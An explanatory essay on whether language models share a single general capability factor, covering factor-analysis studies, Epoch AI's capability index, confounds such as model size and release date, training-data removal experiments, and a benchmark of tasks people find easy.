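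In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence explained this. Psychologists still argue about whether general intelligence is something real in the brain or only a convenient summary of the scores. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one dimension, called a *general factor*, typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. In language models, the general factor often accounts for much more of the variation.

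### A general factor from four models

Suppose four invented models take three tests, and model D is much newer and larger than the rest.

| Model | Law | Programming | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The average on every test is 50. The calculation of the correlation between law and programming starts by multiplying each model's differences from the average on the two tests. The products are 0 for A and B, 400 for C (−20 times −20) and 1,600 for D (40 times 40), which add up to 2,000. The total would have been 2,400 if the two columns had been identical, so the correlation is 2,000 divided by 2,400, or 0.83. The other two pairs of tests give the same result.

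The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the test scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, after rescaling the tests so that they all vary equally. Tests that agree more with the others get more weight. Here all three agree equally, so the component amounts to the average score. When $k$ tests all correlate at $r$, and $r$ is positive, the component's share of the total variation is

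$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}=\frac{1+2\times 0.83}{3}\approx 0.89$$

One number therefore captures 89 percent of the differences in the table, compared with a third if the tests had been unrelated.

Without model D, the correlation between any two tests drops to −0.5. Among A, B and C, models that are better at law tend to be worse at programming. The general factor appeared only because the sample included model D, which was better at everything, and the scores don't show why.

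### One factor or several

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used factor analysis, a related method that looks for a few hidden abilities behind the variation that tests share. They found three factors, none of them dominant, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. The three were related, but not closely. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse. The study covered 29 models, a small sample for this method, and the statistical fit was poor.

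Later studies mostly found one large factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes its first component as a general capability and the next two as reasoning and programming. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both analysed results from the firm Artificial Analysis, so their agreement partly reflects shared data.

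| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% by three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% by the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | 12 | 79% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |

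The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the smallest share the first component can capture falls as the number of tests rises. That minimum is 20 percent with five tests and about 4 percent with 27.

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one dimension is enough to describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which places models and tests on the same scale. A model scores well on tests far below its position and badly on tests far above it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's position on this scale predicts its actual scores well. But in a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component captured only about half of the variation. The variety of the tests, which included watching video, operating a computer and running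 a factory in a video game, may explain the lower figure.

The second component in that analysis was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's choice to concentrate on coding agents, and takes it as a sign that skill at coding doesn't automatically bring exceptional skill at mathematics.

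Zhu also tested whether one number is enough by using models' scores on other tests to predict their scores on four tests of paid or practical work. The average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The three factors' advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. A model's average therefore gives a buyer most of the information available from these tests, but probably not all of it.

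### Size, dates and money

A general factor doesn't show that one ability helps another. A company with more money can train a larger model on more text of every kind, and the model will get better at both law and programming even if the two have nothing in common.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined how much of the correlation between abilities is explained by model size, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as following a series of swaps or recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that a model's number of weights could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation but not most of it. The rest could come from a real link between abilities, or from other advantages that some models have over others of the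 same size, such as more or better training text.

Kearns also argues that including size in the analysis breaks up the dominant factor. One factor explained 72 percent of the variation that the puzzles shared when size was left out, while three large factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent when it was included. But the analysis that included size also rescaled the scores, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same result, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The factor therefore seems to have been broken up by the rescaling rather than by the control for size. The number of factors a study finds can evidently depend on technical choices like this.

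Developers seldom publish the size of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' general factor scores. Removing its influence lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, but with only 96 cases, the true change could be anything from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

Krakauer split models by period and found that the first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer sees signs of growing specialisation as developers trained models to reason at length, but four models are far too few to establish that. Models from a short period are also closer in overall strength, so their particular strengths account for more of the variation, as in the worked example without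 model D.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it makes them better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to pay to improve each one, but they can afford to improve them all and customers want them to. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data fits the contingent world, though such training might also improve other skills.

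### Taking out one kind of training data

Telling these possibilities apart requires an experiment. A developer could train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, but leave one kind of material out of the second model's training data. If the second model is weaker only in the matching ability, that ability depends on its own data. If it is weaker in other abilities too, those abilities depend on the same material. If it is hardly weaker at all, the rest of the training must supply the ability.

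Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, came close to running this experiment when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It wanted to limit misuse of the model, which anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how well the models exploited real software flaws in a test. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of the new model trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent.

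The new model therefore kept about five-sixths of its improvement without the material. This remaining improvement most likely comes from its general skill with software, since finding a flaw in a program largely depends on understanding what the program does. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5. These results support a consequence claim that few people made before deep learning, that a machine good enough at programming will also be fairly good at breaking into computers.

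The experiment had several weaknesses. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the model may already have learned about cyberattacks from K3's training. Filters also miss some material, and ordinary programming discussions often cover security bugs. To learn how far hacking skill supports other abilities, Moonshot would also have to compare the two versions on unrelated tests.

Removing facts can have a much larger effect. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training text, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did little better than guessing on questions about that subject, and their unrelated abilities didn't suffer. The difference from Moonshot's result makes sense, because a model can find a flaw in a program by reading the program, but it can't easily work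 out an obscure fact about a virus from text that never mentions it.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues compared small models trained only on ordinary text with others also trained on computer code. Adding code made the models up to twelve times better at programming, and it improved their reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 percent and their general knowledge by up to 4 percent. So training one ability can improve others, though in this case it improved them much less than it improved programming itself. Both of the possibilities Epoch AI described therefore seem to be partly true.

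### What people find easy

Two tests can correlate perfectly even if models are better at one than the other. If every model in the worked example lost 20 points on counting objects, all the correlations would stay the same. Correlations compare models with one another, so finding a model's weak spots requires an outside standard, usually human performance.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models against a well-educated adult on ten broad, equally weighted abilities taken from psychologists' theories of human intelligence. GPT-4 got 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60 percent. GPT-5 had full or nearly full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. People need that ability to acquire their knowledge, whereas a language model gets its knowledge in training.

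*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models for weaknesses on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants that might, for example, use different names or a different layout. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 18 models every question six times.

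The five best models answered correctly 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries. The top five averaged 86 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent. If that model's mistakes had been randomly distributed, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 percent of the time. It did better because it failed a few particular questions almost every time and was very reliable on the rest.

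A model that fails one question often answers closely related ones correctly. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised this kind of gap, though it is the exception here.

Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to sort the wrong answers, and it classified 73 percent as mistakes in visual perception. The most common of these were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. Since 58 percent of the questions included pictures, such mistakes would have made up a large share in any case. But human volunteers did best on the visual questions and worst on those involving mathematics and following procedures, while models did the reverse. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

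Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the exam overstates how often models go wrong in ordinary use. Individual volunteers, working without a calculator, were right 91 percent of the time on the original questions in the final exam, but nobody tested whether they would have answered consistently.

The exam also included a small experiment on how separate a model's abilities are. Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, which is a setting developers can control. The share of mathematical and procedural families it got completely right fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, while the share for vision fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent. If one underlying ability governed both, the vision score should also have fallen sharply. More reasoning can't help much if the model has misperceived the picture.

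Two models with similar overall scores can also differ greatly on this exam. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, but Fable 5.2 got only 74 percent of the families completely right, while Astra got 92 percent. Most of the difference came from questions about vision and space. That fits a pattern that Epoch AI found in older Claude models and that a single index doesn't show.

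### Whether biology research needs a whole mind

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that a machine with human-like performance in biology research would need a whole mind, one that could also learn other jobs. This is plausible for people, since a good biologist could probably have become an engineer or a lawyer.

Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had generalised even more than he had argued. Its wide range of skills seemed to support the case for generality over separate tools for separate tasks. One objection is that his earlier text doesn't clearly predict anything like GPT-3.

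The reply seems right. Yudkowsky claims in the passage that a machine needs breadth to do research as people do. GPT-3 had breadth but could not do research, which is compatible with his claim, but the claim gives no reason to expect it. If anything, the passage suggests that a machine able to turn to many kinds of work would be close to a human mind, whereas GPT-3 could attempt many tasks years before models could do most of them well.

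Yudkowsky's claim is untested. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 showed in 2020 that a program could predict the shapes of proteins, which biologists had been trying to do for about fifty years, and it can do nothing outside that field. But predicting shapes is only one task in biology, and his claim was about research as a whole. General-purpose models that help with research can also write contracts and fix software, as he would have expected, but their developers trained them for all of this at once, so their breadth isn't evidence that biology requires it. A specialised system that ran a research programme as well as a good biologist but could not learn bookkeeping would refute the claim, and nobody has built one.

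Models' uneven abilities make it less clear what a "whole mind" would be. A biologist at the bench counts colonies in a dish, reads faint bands on a gel and handles delicate equipment. Models are least reliable at visual tasks like these, and robots still lag at handling the equipment. A model could therefore match a professor at choosing experiments and interpreting results before it could replace the technician who carries out the experiments.
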